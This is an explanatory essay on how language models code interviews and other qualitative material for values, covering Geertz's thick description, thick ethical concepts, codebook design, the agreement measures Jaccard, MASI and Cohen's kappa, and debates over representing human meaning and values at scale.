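# Language models as interpreters of values in interviews, stories and other qualitative material

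## Thick description, thick concepts and how interviews are coded

Anthropologists, sociologists and other qualitative researchers learn what a community cares about largely by recording interviews, life stories and ordinary talk, and then interpreting the words. Much of that interpretation is qualitative coding, in which a reader attaches short labels, or codes, to passages to record what each one expresses. A team studying what parents want for their children might label one answer "dignity" and another "religious aspiration", and later count the labels, compare mothers with fathers, or reread everything under a single label. Coding is slow, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* that it is hard to scale up because it requires repeated close reading and consistent judgment across large volumes of text.

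Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can label a passage from a list of codes, and researchers have used them this way since at least 2023. But a label can look sensible and still miss what the speaker meant. Long before language models existed, anthropologists writing about thick description and moral philosophers writing about thick concepts argued over what it takes to get the meaning right.

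### Thick description

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the term "thick description", and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, retells Ryle's example of two boys who rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, but the second boy is communicating. He moves his eyelid on purpose, to someone in particular, to pass on a particular message, in a code they both know, and without the others present catching on. When a public code makes the movement a signal, moving the eyelid on purpose is winking, not a separate act that comes before the wink.

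Then a third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and because he doubts his talent as a mimic, he practises at home in front of a mirror. The camera still records only the movement of an eyelid. "He contracted his right eyelid" is a thin description of all these cases. A thin description records behaviour, or in other settings quantities, without what it means to the people involved. "He is rehearsing a parody of his friend's clumsy wink" is a thick description, because it includes that meaning and the context that supplies it.

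Geertz applied the idea to whole ways of life. He saw culture as "webs of significance" that people have spun themselves, and thought that studying it meant searching for meaning rather than for laws, as an experimental science would. He illustrated this with a story an informant told him in Morocco in 1968 about events of 1912. Robbers killed two visitors in the shop of a Jewish trader named Cohen and took his goods. Traditional rules entitled Cohen to an indemnity of four or five times the value of the stolen goods, so he set out with a Berber sheikh, his partner in a trade pact that the French had officially abolished, and captured the flock of the robbers' tribe. The two Berber groups negotiated and agreed on five hundred sheep. When Cohen drove them home, the French accused him of spying for the rebels, jailed him and kept the sheep. A thin description would record a man arriving with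 many sheep, but not that Cohen and the Berbers saw them as a debt properly paid while the French saw them as evidence against him. Geertz begins his analysis by separating the Jewish, Berber and French frames of interpretation, then asks how they came into conflict.

Geertz writes that what anthropologists call data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions". The informant had already interpreted the affair before Geertz heard of it, and Geertz then interpreted the informant's account. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, points out that Geertz differs from Ryle here. Ryle treats a thick description as a thin one with adverbial information added, whereas Geertz holds that the anthropologist never has access to the thin version. If Geertz is right, an interview transcript already contains interpretation before a human or machine codes it.

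The need for thick description is clearest when someone tries to infer values from behaviour. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, recalls Geertz's account of the Balinese cockfight, where a man may stake a large part of his yearly income at even odds on a bird that is visibly outmatched. The bet is financially foolish, but he makes it to show allegiance and save face, so an observer who inferred his values from the odds would get them wrong.

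Thickness comes in degrees, and verbal descriptions are not always thicker than numerical ones. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to automate part of the work of thick description. They give gross domestic product as a typical thin description because it cannot distinguish buying a house from choosing a home. They add that plenty of qualitative data is thin too, and that a figure built from several variables can capture some thick elements.

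### The speaker's words and the analyst's

A year after the book, Geertz's *From the Native's Point of View* (1974) added a second distinction, borrowed from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. People naturally and effortlessly use experience-near concepts to say what they or their fellows see, feel or think, while specialists use experience-distant concepts for scientific, philosophical or practical ends. "Love" is experience-near and "object cathexis" is experience-distant. "Caste" is near for Hindus, and "social stratification" is distant for nearly everyone. The difference is again one of degree ("fear" is nearer than "phobia"), and Geertz does not rank one sort above the other. An ethnographer who uses only distant concepts produces something like "an ethnography of witchcraft as written by a geometer", while one who uses only near concepts gets lost in local detail.

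On this view, the ethnographer has to understand the near concepts well enough to connect them with the distant ones, but does not have to feel what the informants feel. Geertz describes a young man in Java whose wife had suddenly died and who greeted everyone with a set smile and formal apologies for her absence. He was working hard to be *alus*, roughly "refined" or "smooth", which the Javanese think a person should be in both feeling and outward conduct. He told Geertz that one has to "be smooth inside and out". Someone who knew only about the smile might take it for coldness.

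### Thick and thin concepts

*Alus* both describes a way of being and praises it, so it is a good example of what philosophers call a thick concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists "kind", "courageous", "selfish" and "cruel" as thick concepts, and discusses "chaste" as one that belongs to a particular sexual morality. Thin concepts, such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", evaluate with little or no description. Someone who calls an act bad condemns it but leaves open nearly everything about what happened. Calling it selfish normally condemns it too, but the word applies only if the person gave herself some undue priority over others.

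The label "thick concept" goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who used it in 1985 and seems to have taken "thick" from Ryle and Geertz. The shared word can cause confusion, because a thick concept always evaluates, while a thick description need not (the account of the boy at the mirror does not). The two kinds of thinness are also close to opposites, since a thin description lacks meaning and value, while a thin concept has value but lacks descriptive detail. Thick descriptions and thick concepts are both tied to culture. Two societies may understand courage so differently that they have different concepts of it, and some may have no such concept. Philosophers dispute whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated, but the working definition, a concept that describes and evaluates at once, holds either way.

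### Coding one passage

Suppose an interviewer asks a mother who works as a cleaner what she hopes for her son. The passage is invented:

> He should finish school and work in an office, not clean other people's houses the way I do. It isn't the money. I want him to live with dignity, so that nobody calls him "boy" when he's forty. And when I'm old he'll look after me, as I looked after my mother.

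The researchers have a codebook, a list of codes with their definitions and examples. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) requires five verbal parts in each entry: a label, a definition, a rule for what to include, a rule for what to exclude, and an example. An entry for this study might read as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Dignity |
| Definition | The speaker hopes the child will live as someone whom others respect. |
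| Include | Hopes that the child will escape humiliation, begging or contempt. |
| Exclude | Hopes for a particular job or income as such; use "ambition". |
| Example | A father wants his daughter to be able to look anyone in the eye. |

The codebook also has entries for "ambition" and for "duty", which covers obligations between parents and children. A human coder assigns "dignity" and "duty" to the passage. She considers "ambition" because of the office but decides against it, since the mother has said that money is not the reason and values the office as a place where people do not call a grown man "boy".

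That last step shows why a value code usually applies a thick concept. The transcript doesn't label anything as an affront, so the coder has to recognize that calling a man of forty "boy" is a humiliation, which requires a standard of how people ought to treat one another. A code such as "mentions school" requires no such standard. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian make the same point about research terms like wellbeing and resilience, which they say can't be defined without an evaluative standard, often a controversial one. The coder need not share the mother's values to record them, but she has to know what the mother would count as dignity, or she will apply her own idea of it without noticing.

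Geertz's distinction between experience-near and experience-distant concepts also applies to the codebook entry. "Dignity" is experience-near when the mother uses it. As a codebook heading with an exclusion rule, it is somewhat closer to the analyst's concepts. A count of how many parents "value dignity" uses the mother's word but measures the codebook's concept.

### Where the codes come from

The coder above worked deductively, applying a codebook that already existed. In inductive coding, the researcher develops the codes from the material. Someone who started with these interviews and without a codebook might have arrived at the code "not being talked down to", which is closer to what the mother described and which few people would have thought of in advance.

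Models can code deductively or inductively, depending mostly on the instructions. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) sets out a typical deductive prompt, with separate sections for the text, the code's name or definition, and the task with its rating scale. The inductive prompt in *LLM or Human?* (2026) includes up to four worked examples and an instruction not to force predefined categories onto the responses, and it allows new codes that are not in the examples. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), which used interviews about the wellbeing of software engineers, the model had to return each segment of text with its codes and an explanation.

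Inductive coding leaves a larger decision to the model, because whoever writes the codes decides which distinctions can be counted later. Tamme and colleagues gave eight models the same fifteen interviews on each of six workplace topics and asked each model for a codebook. GPT-4.1 produced an average of 15 codes per topic, and DeepSeek v4-pro produced 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for several subjects, including working hours, protected time and recovery, and stress, while GPT-4.1 used three broader codes. A researcher who adopted GPT-4.1's list could not directly count how often employees spoke of protected time. This difference does not make either list better, and the study had no human codebook to compare them with.

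Researchers disagree more deeply about what coding is for. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, the search for patterns of meaning across a set of texts. In *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke (2024) sort such methods into three clusters. Coding-reliability methods use structured coding and aim to show that it is accurate. Codebook methods keep much of the structure but do not treat accuracy as the main test of quality. Reflexive thematic analysis, their own approach, makes the analyst's position and judgment part of the interpretation. On this view, the analyst produces themes rather than finding them in the data, and her subjectivity is a resource. "Deductive" reflexive work therefore uses a theory as a lens for reading instead of sorting passages into predetermined categories.

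*When Antibiotics Are Refused*, an interview study of patients and providers in Jordan, illustrates reflexive coding. One researcher led the coding. A second read six early transcripts and discussed them with her colleague, and the team used their differing readings to rethink assumptions and the boundaries of codes. They deliberately calculated no agreement statistic. If a second coder had labelled the mother's passage "ambition", a coding-reliability team would have looked for the error or tightened the definition, while a reflexive team would have asked what that coder had noticed.

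Researchers can also take an interpretation back to the people it is about and ask whether they recognize it, which is called member checking. The mother might accept "dignity", or she might say that both coders have it wrong and that she was mostly talking about her own employer.

### How a model codes the passage

Tamme and colleagues first divided the transcripts into units, keeping each speaking turn of up to 80 words whole and splitting longer turns at the ends of sentences. They also removed the interviewer's questions. This can strip out relevant context, as they acknowledge, because a reply like "yes, of course" means little without the question it answers.

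The next step is to write the prompt. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2023) used an early version that instructed the model to read the codebook and the text, choose the most applicable code, and give its reason. Allowing only one code would have excluded half of the human's reading of the mother's passage. In *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, Dunivin (2024) wrote a fuller prompt sequence for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a role for the model, the definition of the code, an instruction to justify the decision, and a fixed format for the decision that another program can read. For the mother's passage, such a prompt might cast the model as a qualitative coder, supply the passage and the entries for "dignity", "duty" and "ambition", and ask for a reason for and against each code, followed by a list of those that apply. The model would write its reasons and then the list, which a script would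 copy into a table.

Suppose the model codes the mother's passage as "ambition" because it reads "live with dignity" as a restatement of the wish for an office job, and the exclusion rule sends job hopes to "ambition". This is a defensible application of the written entry, but it doesn't account for the word "boy". Dunivin had a similar problem with a codebook on how newspapers portray the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. People who had helped develop the codes understood much that was never written down, while GPT-4 had only the text. It kept reading the code "Academic Repute", meant for passages in which academics invoke Du Bois, as a code for his standing as an academic. Rewording the definition never helped, but retitling the code "Out of the Mouth of Academics" did. For the mother's passage, it might help to add a line saying that a job counts under "dignity" when the speaker wants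 it for the respect it brings.

Researchers differ on whether to add worked examples to the prompt. Tang and colleagues, who had GPT-4.1 score interviews with mathematics teachers, settled on five. Dunivin left them out after finding that details from the examples influenced GPT-4's decisions about long historical passages. Because a model can give different answers to identical input, researchers also commonly run the same prompt several times and take the majority answer. Tang and colleagues ran theirs ten times. Split answers show which passages a person should check.

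Tamme and colleagues let the models return an empty list when no code applied, discarded codes that were not in the codebook, and recorded skipped units as uncoded. An empty cell in their data can therefore mean either that no code applied or that the model failed to return a valid one.

### Measuring agreement

Jaccard similarity is a simple measure of agreement when each passage can carry several codes. It is the number of codes that both coders assigned, divided by the number that either assigned. The human gave {dignity, duty} and the model {duty, ambition}. They share one code out of three, so the similarity is 1/3. Tamme and colleagues use a stricter measure, MASI, which multiplies the Jaccard figure by a weight for the type of overlap. The weight is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing.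 The two readings of the mother therefore have a MASI score of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

Researchers usually measure agreement on a single code across many passages with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two coders would reach by chance. Suppose the human and the model have each decided whether "dignity" applies to each of 100 passages.

| | Model applies it | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
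| Human applies it | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Human does not | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 75 passages, or 85%. But most passages have nothing to do with dignity, and two coders who scattered their labels at random, at these same rates, would agree often as well. Both would apply the code in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of cases and both would withhold it in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which makes 71% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the coders actually fill:

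κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, "substantial" agreement begins at 0.61, and two coders who agree on 85 of 100 passages can still fall short of it.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when a code is very rare or very common. On one theme in Tang and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 matched the human score for 93% of transcripts, but kappa was only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement. Taking the majority of ten runs raised agreement to 97% and kappa to 0.49. When few speakers mention a value, raw percentage agreement is therefore weak evidence that a model codes it well, and a low kappa may depend on a handful of passages.

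The wording of the prompt also affects kappa. In Dunivin's study, asking GPT-4 to justify its decisions raised average kappa across nine codes from 0.59 to 0.68. Tang and colleagues found a similar gain with GPT-4.1, from 0.49 to 0.60, but only after they had refined their instructions against passages that people had already coded. With the unrefined prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered kappa from 0.43 to 0.36.

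Both measures show how consistently coders agree, not whether they are right. Tamme and colleagues repeated each model's coding three times and scored the agreement on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Runs of the same model using its own codebook scored between 0.76 and 0.92, while different models using one shared codebook scored about 0.69. Those figures count passages that both coders left blank as full agreement. Two models would also score a perfect 1 on the mother's passage if both took her to be talking about office work.

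## Theory: the case for describing meaning at scale with models

An ethnographer can write a thick description of one village, but a health service or a social media company deals with millions of people and knows them mostly through numbers. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers and colleagues argue that language models could change this by writing and reading interpretations in bulk. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment, so its case depends on its reasoning.

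Social media platforms began as tools for keeping in touch and came to rank posts by likes, views and shares. After campaigners demanded "time well spent", at least one platform said it would favour meaningful interactions, but critics disputed whether it had done more than replace one shallow metric with another. From this history, Kommers and colleagues conclude that looking for a better metric is a mistake, because metrics are the wrong format for recording what matters to people.

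### Four premises

The argument begins with legibility, an idea from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials cannot take in what every citizen wants because asking everyone would produce too many different answers, so they devise standard measures and act on those. Whatever the measures capture is legible to the institution, meaning its staff and machines can record and process it, and the institution effectively ignores the rest. Schmer-Galunder recalls Scott's example of eighteenth-century German foresters, who wanted timber they could count, so they planted trees at even intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Yields rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. Generations later, the soil was poor, storms and disease were destroying more trees, and the forests were dying.

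A music streaming service is a milder case. It can record which artists a listener plays most, but not whether she plays them while working or entertaining friends, or whether she likes a song for its beat or its lyrics.

Kommers and colleagues claim that institutions working at scale have only ever been able to read numbers, because comparing millions of cases requires describing them all in the same terms, which numbers make possible. For example, the World Health Organization's constitution defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, but hospitals judge themselves by length of stay and readmission rates.

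The third premise is that this standardization removes the context that gives an act its meaning. The example is the Kula ring, which the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described in 1922. Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of the exchanges would not explain the voyages, because it would leave out what the objects signified about achievement and standing.

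Finally, language models can now do at least part of the work of both writing thick descriptions and making sense of them. This work was a bottleneck because only people could do it. Kommers and colleagues think institutions could already represent meaning well if they could employ enough anthropologists, historians and literary critics.

Scholars have complained about metrics for decades, so most of what is new in the paper's argument is its claim about models. That claim is empirical, and the paper does not test it. The paper gives two conditions for it. Models must be able to produce descriptions close to a human interpreter's, and someone must be able to convert those descriptions into a form computer systems can act on without losing what made them thick. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) is discouraging evidence on the first condition. It tested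 seven models, from the small Llama 3.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 567 accounts of rituals from 73 cultures. But newer models have overtaken all seven, and the task was to record features such as a ritual's function and duration, which is closer to deductive coding than to thick description.

*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) raises a different concern, that users rather than models attribute cultural meaning to what a model writes. Text that reads like Geertz's thick description may be thick only because a knowledgeable reader supplies the missing cultural meaning.

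The conclusion also doesn't fully follow from the premise about numbers. Officials standardize partly because they cannot read a million life stories, and a model would help with that. But they also standardize to compare cases, and they would still need to do so if a model made the reading easier. A housing office with one flat and two hundred applicants has to rank the applicants, and two hundred excellent thick descriptions would not give it a ranking.

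### A new code for every case

Domain-agnostic qualitative coding is the proposal that comes closest to dealing with this. Ordinarily, a researcher develops a codebook for one dataset, tests it and trains other people to use it. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a model could draft a code for the case at hand and apply it, while people check a sample of the results. The procedure would stay the same across fields, but the codes would change with the context, and the output would still be a number that an institution could use.

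Suppose an education authority did this with interviews about parents' hopes. For a group of cleaners, the model might draft the code "not being talked down to" and rate each parent from 0 to 4. For a group of farmers, it might draft "keeping the land in the family". Each scale suits its own group, but a 3 on one can't be compared with a 3 on the other. To compare the groups, the model would have to merge both codes into something like "status", which brings back the standardization. Checking a sample wouldn't catch every mistake either. A checker can see that the model applied its code to the wrong passage, but she would have to reread the interviews without looking at the codes to notice a distinction the model never drew.

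The proposal also fits poorly with the paper's title, because Kommers and colleagues hold that all metrics eventually fail as proxies for what people care about, and this procedure also ends in a metric. Their best defence is that thickness comes in degrees, so a number from a code fitted to its context may lose less meaning than a number from a universal scale. That is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than that models can make human meaning legible at scale.

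### Five challenges

Domain-agnostic coding is meant to address the first of five challenges, which is that meaning exists only in context. A swastika means something different in Western Europe than in a Buddhist country. Adding a "country" field to a database does not capture the difference, because nobody can list in advance which parts of the context will matter.

A second challenge is that the same material supports several good interpretations. One reader of a college application sees technical focus and leadership, another sees a creative and emotionally attuned person, and a third sees perfectionism and fear of risk. Kommers and colleagues want systems to keep such readings side by side instead of settling on one. When a term has several legitimate meanings, settling on one is a failure known as ambiguity collapse. As an early sign that models can help, they cite work on dog whistles,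 phrases that sound acceptable to most people but carry a more offensive message to a few. This is weak support, because the models in that work distinguished benign uses from coded ones, which means choosing one meaning rather than keeping several.

The next two challenges concern what a description should contain. It needs both experience-near and experience-distant concepts, such as the gambler's "slot machine" and the AI researcher's "n-armed bandit". It also has to distinguish what something means from how much it means. Two parents might both rate the importance of their hopes for a child as nine out of ten but hope for different things. Kommers and colleagues admit that it is still an open question how to get from the content of a meaning to its psychological magnitude, which is a serious gap in a proposal that is meant to produce numbers.

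Their last challenge is that people make meaning rather than find it. In psychological experiments, people rated the same events in their lives as more or less meaningful depending on the story the events appeared in. A model that helps someone keep a journal may therefore change the meaning it is supposed to record.

### Why text may not be enough

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, begin with nearly the same diagnosis. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues want to align this whole "stack" of institutions and software with what people value. They also call for thick representations, but they object to leaving values in ordinary prose for a model to interpret, an approach close to the one Kommers and colleagues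 recommend.

The oldest of three ways to represent values is the preference model, familiar from economics. It records that a person ranks one outcome above another, but not why. If she puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Their sample probably favored papers that rely on preferences, because they drew it from papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training models on human feedback. Still, those four works did much to define the field.

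In the newer approach, values-as-text, developers write principles in natural language, such as an instruction to be helpful, and rely on the model to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Being helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining only the concepts. The instruction doesn't specify which, and the model may respond differently next time. Free text can also include slogans. Someone who writes "Family Values" may be declaring a political loyalty or expressing a real concern about children, and readers can't tell which from the words alone. GPT-4 had a similar problem on a small scale in Dunivin's study, where it kept misreading the code "Academic Repute".

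A thick model of value adds structure to the text by setting rules for what can count as a value and how values relate to one another. These rules don't determine which values to hold, much as a grammar constrains sentences without determining what people say. They might require that a value concern living well rather than a means to something else, come from an actual social practice, remain valid from different people's standpoints, or improve on the value it replaces.

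The paper's main worked example is moral graph elicitation, which three of its core authors, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, had developed earlier. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks them to reflect on what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. People who at first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion turned out to care about things like whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and an algorithm uses the resulting graph to pick the wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

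That is an impressive figure for such a divisive question, but people can find a process fair even if it didn't record their values correctly. And since the interviewer was a language model, the method still relies on a model's interpretation, though this now happens during the interview, when the person can at least object.

The invented mother who wants her son to work in an office and "live with dignity" shows how the formats differ.

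| Format | What it might record about her |
|---|---|
| Preference model | She ranks an office job above a cleaning job for her son. |
| Values-as-text | "I want him to live with dignity." |
| Thick model of value | When she judges a future for her son, she pays attention to whether people will treat him as an equal. |
| Thick description | She wants the office because people call grown men who clean houses "boy", and she knows this from her own working life. |

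The two papers cite each other's work as kindred, but neither spells out where they disagree. By the standard of Edelman and colleagues, a thick description in ordinary prose is theoretically thin, because it commits its author to no account of what values are or how they fit together. Kommers and colleagues regard standardization itself as harmful to meaning, and a required format is a kind of standardization. This difference would affect how the mother's words are treated. Moral graph elicitation screens out anything that is merely a means to an end, so the office job would probably be left out. An ethnographer would keep it, because it is the best clue to what she means by dignity. An ethnographer would also keep a slogan, and ask what people were doing when they repeated it.

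For recording what a community cares about, the looser format seems better, since filtering material before understanding it can discard the evidence. Structure is more useful when a system will act on people's behalf and someone has to trace its mistakes. This is a judgment about two research programmes rather than their results, and Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. In *Model Integrity and Character*, a post from February 2026, the Meaning Alignment Institute applies the same standard of structure to the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the character of its model Claude. The institute welcomes the document's division of honesty into seven components, but complains that the document "still lacks a type system", meaning formal rules for what counts as a value and how to compare or revise values.

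### The objections

Kommers and colleagues list several objections to their own proposal and reply directly to only one of them.

They worry first about hidden standardization. Anyone can look up how a hospital defines a readmission and argue with the definition. When a model writes a fresh description of every patient, the descriptions appear to follow no template, even though the same model brings the habits it acquired in training to each one. A doctor who sees one description at a time cannot notice a pattern that runs through thousands. Experiments on homogenization, the narrowing of interpretations compared with the range people produce, can test whether models really do this. Smart and colleagues see a related danger in AI development, where researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and model judges, so fewer people can contest the values that go into a system.

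The opposite worry is surveillance, which becomes a greater risk if the proposal succeeds. The state in George Orwell's *1984* needed legions of spies and informants to police thoughts, but a state with enough personal data and automated interpretation could manage without them. The paper gives no answer to this worry, and it is hard to see how changing the format of the descriptions could address it. An accurate thick description would have shown the French that Cohen, the trader in Geertz's Moroccan story, was not a spy, but it would also have revealed his outlawed trade pact to them.

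Kommers and colleagues reply to one objection, that the problem is political because powerful institutions probably would not use good descriptions well even if they had them. They call this a significant concern but answer that political solutions first need technological ones to support them. That may be true of some reforms, but a hospital that judges itself by length of stay has a reason for doing so, and a richer account of its patients would not remove that reason. Edelman and colleagues take this objection more seriously, treating distorted incentives as part of the problem and proposing changes to markets and regulation alongside new ways of representing values.

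A deeper objection comes from the historian of science Donna Haraway, who argued in 1988 that all knowledge is partial and comes from somebody in a particular body, place and time. Scientists who present their view as neutral are therefore imposing a local view without admitting it. Kommers and colleagues concede that, on her account, their proposal could become a more powerful tool for imposing one way of seeing on many cultures.

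*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same authors, starts from Haraway's claim that no legitimate "view from nowhere" exists. It draws on hermeneutics, the theory of how to interpret things and justify the interpretation, and asks that a model's output carry a clear statement of the perspective it offers. Such a statement helps, but it is easier to give for a person than for a model. An ethnographer can say where she grew up and who paid for her fieldwork. A model learns from authors who contradict one another, and its developers then adjust it, so it is unclear what an honest statement of its position would contain.

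Schmer-Galunder would go further and return the authority to interpret to the communities being described. She also points out that anthropologists built many of their influential concepts in the service of colonial administration, and often mistook one culture's logic for a universal one. Haraway's objection therefore applies to human thick description too, although a model's blind spots can affect many more interpretations than those of one ethnographer writing one book.

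The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad raises the hardest objection to answer, which is that making something legible changes it. On this view, a recommender system that measures people's preferences also creates the categories in which they come to have them. Kommers and colleagues can hardly deny this, since they grant in their fifth challenge that measuring meaning affects how people make it. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans are far more optimistic about measuring culture, but they reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026). They propose a kind of uncertainty principle, by analogy with Heisenberg's in physics. As AI systems get better at measuring a culture's current state, researchers get worse at predicting how it will change, because the same technology now takes part in the culture.

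*Computational Hermeneutics* also accepts this. Kommers and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating AI systems over repeated exchanges instead of in a single test, involving the people who use the system, and examining the cultural setting along with the model's output. These principles are appropriate if Barad is right. For example, if a school began to favour children whose parents spoke of dignity, parents would soon learn to say the word. A model that had coded "dignity" correctly the year before could then apply the same definition perfectly and still be wrong about what the parents meant.

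## Philosophy: whether an outsider can apply a thick concept

If parents learn to say "dignity" because a school rewards it, a coding definition would stop working because they have changed how they talk. Some philosophers think a neutral definition of a thick concept fails even if nobody changes how they talk. If "cruel" combines a neutral description with a condemnation, a coder who doesn't share the speaker's outlook should be able to pick out cruel acts using a careful definition of the descriptive part. But if the two parts can't be separated, a coder using even the best neutral definition will eventually misclassify a new case.

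### A description with a verdict attached

Separabilists hold that a thick concept combines a description and an evaluation that are distinct, at least in principle. R. M. Hare took this view in 1952, and Simon Blackburn later defended a version of it. On a simple separabilist analysis, "rude" means roughly "bad for causing offence by indicating a lack of respect". Someone who saw nothing wrong with giving offence could drop "bad" from this definition and still identify the remarks that everyone else calls rude.

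Inseparabilists such as Bernard Williams hold that a thick concept is a single thing with no neutral part to extract. Blackburn objects that this would make some concepts impossible to criticize. He says that people who call grown women "cute" are responding with admiration or envy to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. A critic who wants to say the admiration is misplaced has to separate it from the appearance. According to *Thick Ethical Concepts*, inseparabilists could answer that "cute" can still imply something general about appearance without that description capturing its full meaning. The critic can then deny that any appearance of that general sort deserves admiration in an adult.

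### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell attacked the separabilist picture in 1981 by imagining an outsider to a close-knit moral community who tries to use one of its words. Applied to "cruel", the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose "cruel" splits into a neutral description and a condemnation, and the description covers exactly the acts that people call cruel.
2. Someone could then learn the description alone and sort acts as well as anyone, including acts of a kind she had never met, without understanding why people condemn them.
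3. Nobody could do this. To go on to new cases as the community does, a person has to understand what its members see in the old ones.
4. So "cruel" does not split in this way.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. It is cruel to mock a child's stammer, to tell a dying man that his sons never loved him, or to leave a dog tied up without water. "Causes suffering" covers all of these, but it also covers dentistry. "Causes needless suffering" excludes dentistry, but only someone who can already judge which suffering is needless can apply it.

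The shapelessness thesis explains why this keeps happening. It holds that cruel acts share no pattern, in neutral terms, that a person could use to recognize new cases from old ones. This is a stronger claim than saying that English lacks words for the pattern. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned from the meaning of "water", and the thesis denies that cruel acts share even a hidden pattern of that kind.

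In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom traces McDowell's reasoning to Wittgenstein. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil adds two correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, sincerely believing that he is going on in the same way. His earlier correct answers did not guarantee that the next would be correct. McDowell thinks that people apply a moral word in the same way because they share a sense of what matters, which the outsider lacks.

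McDowell presents step 3 as something readers will find plausible on reflection. He did not test it, and in 1981 it was hard to see how anyone could.

### Replies to the argument

Separabilists can reject step 1. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that calling a distribution of goods "just" means that it is good and that certain features of how it divides the goods make any distribution with those features good. The word's meaning doesn't specify the features. An outsider who understands this meaning knows that the word describes distributions, but she can't tell whether it applies to equal shares or to shares in proportion to work until she learns which features the community thinks make a distribution good. So she still gets new cases wrong, even though the description and the evaluation are distinct. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, "courageous" is even harder for her to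 apply, because a courageous person accepts harm for the sake of some greater good, so even the descriptive part requires a view about which goals are worth the harm.

Stephan Burton had earlier analysed "selfish" in a similar way, taking it to mean bad in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Which instances are bad depends on the context. For example, taking a benefit may be acceptable if two other people could have had it but unacceptable if seven could have.

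Väyrynen, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues in *Shapelessness in context* (2014) that shapelessness has nothing in particular to do with evaluation. Sensitivity to context may explain much of it. A remark that is rude at a funeral may be acceptable in a barracks, just as someone tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player, and nobody concludes from this that height can't be described in neutral terms.

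These replies weaken the case for inseparabilism but give little support for relying on a codebook. Elstein and Hurka agree with McDowell that an outsider cannot work from a neutral description alone, and Väyrynen thinks a neutral paraphrase that holds in every context is rarely available. A good definition is guaranteed to be enough only on the simple kind of separabilism, which holds that the neutral description covers exactly the right cases, and few philosophers in this debate would now offer a coder that guarantee.

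### Williams's ethnographer

McDowell's outsider cannot imagine the community's point of view. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams describes an ethnographer who can. She comes to understand a community's concept and can anticipate how its members will use it, although she does not share their values. To do this, she has to grasp imaginatively why the concept matters to them, rather than treat it as a strange way of sorting neutral facts. But she doesn't adopt the concept, so she can report that members call an act lewd, and that they are right by their standards, without calling it lewd herself.

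A good coder keeps the same distance from the values she records as Geertz's ethnographer does, but this can be awkward. People who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" avoid calling a woman chaste, but they are also reluctant to say that she isn't or to ask whether she is, because any use of the word seems to imply that morality. A coder who objects to a concept in her codebook has the same problem each time she applies or withholds the code. She could put the label in quotation marks. If she instead renames "chastity" as "sexual restraint", she removes the endorsement but loses the best clue to which kinds of restraint count.

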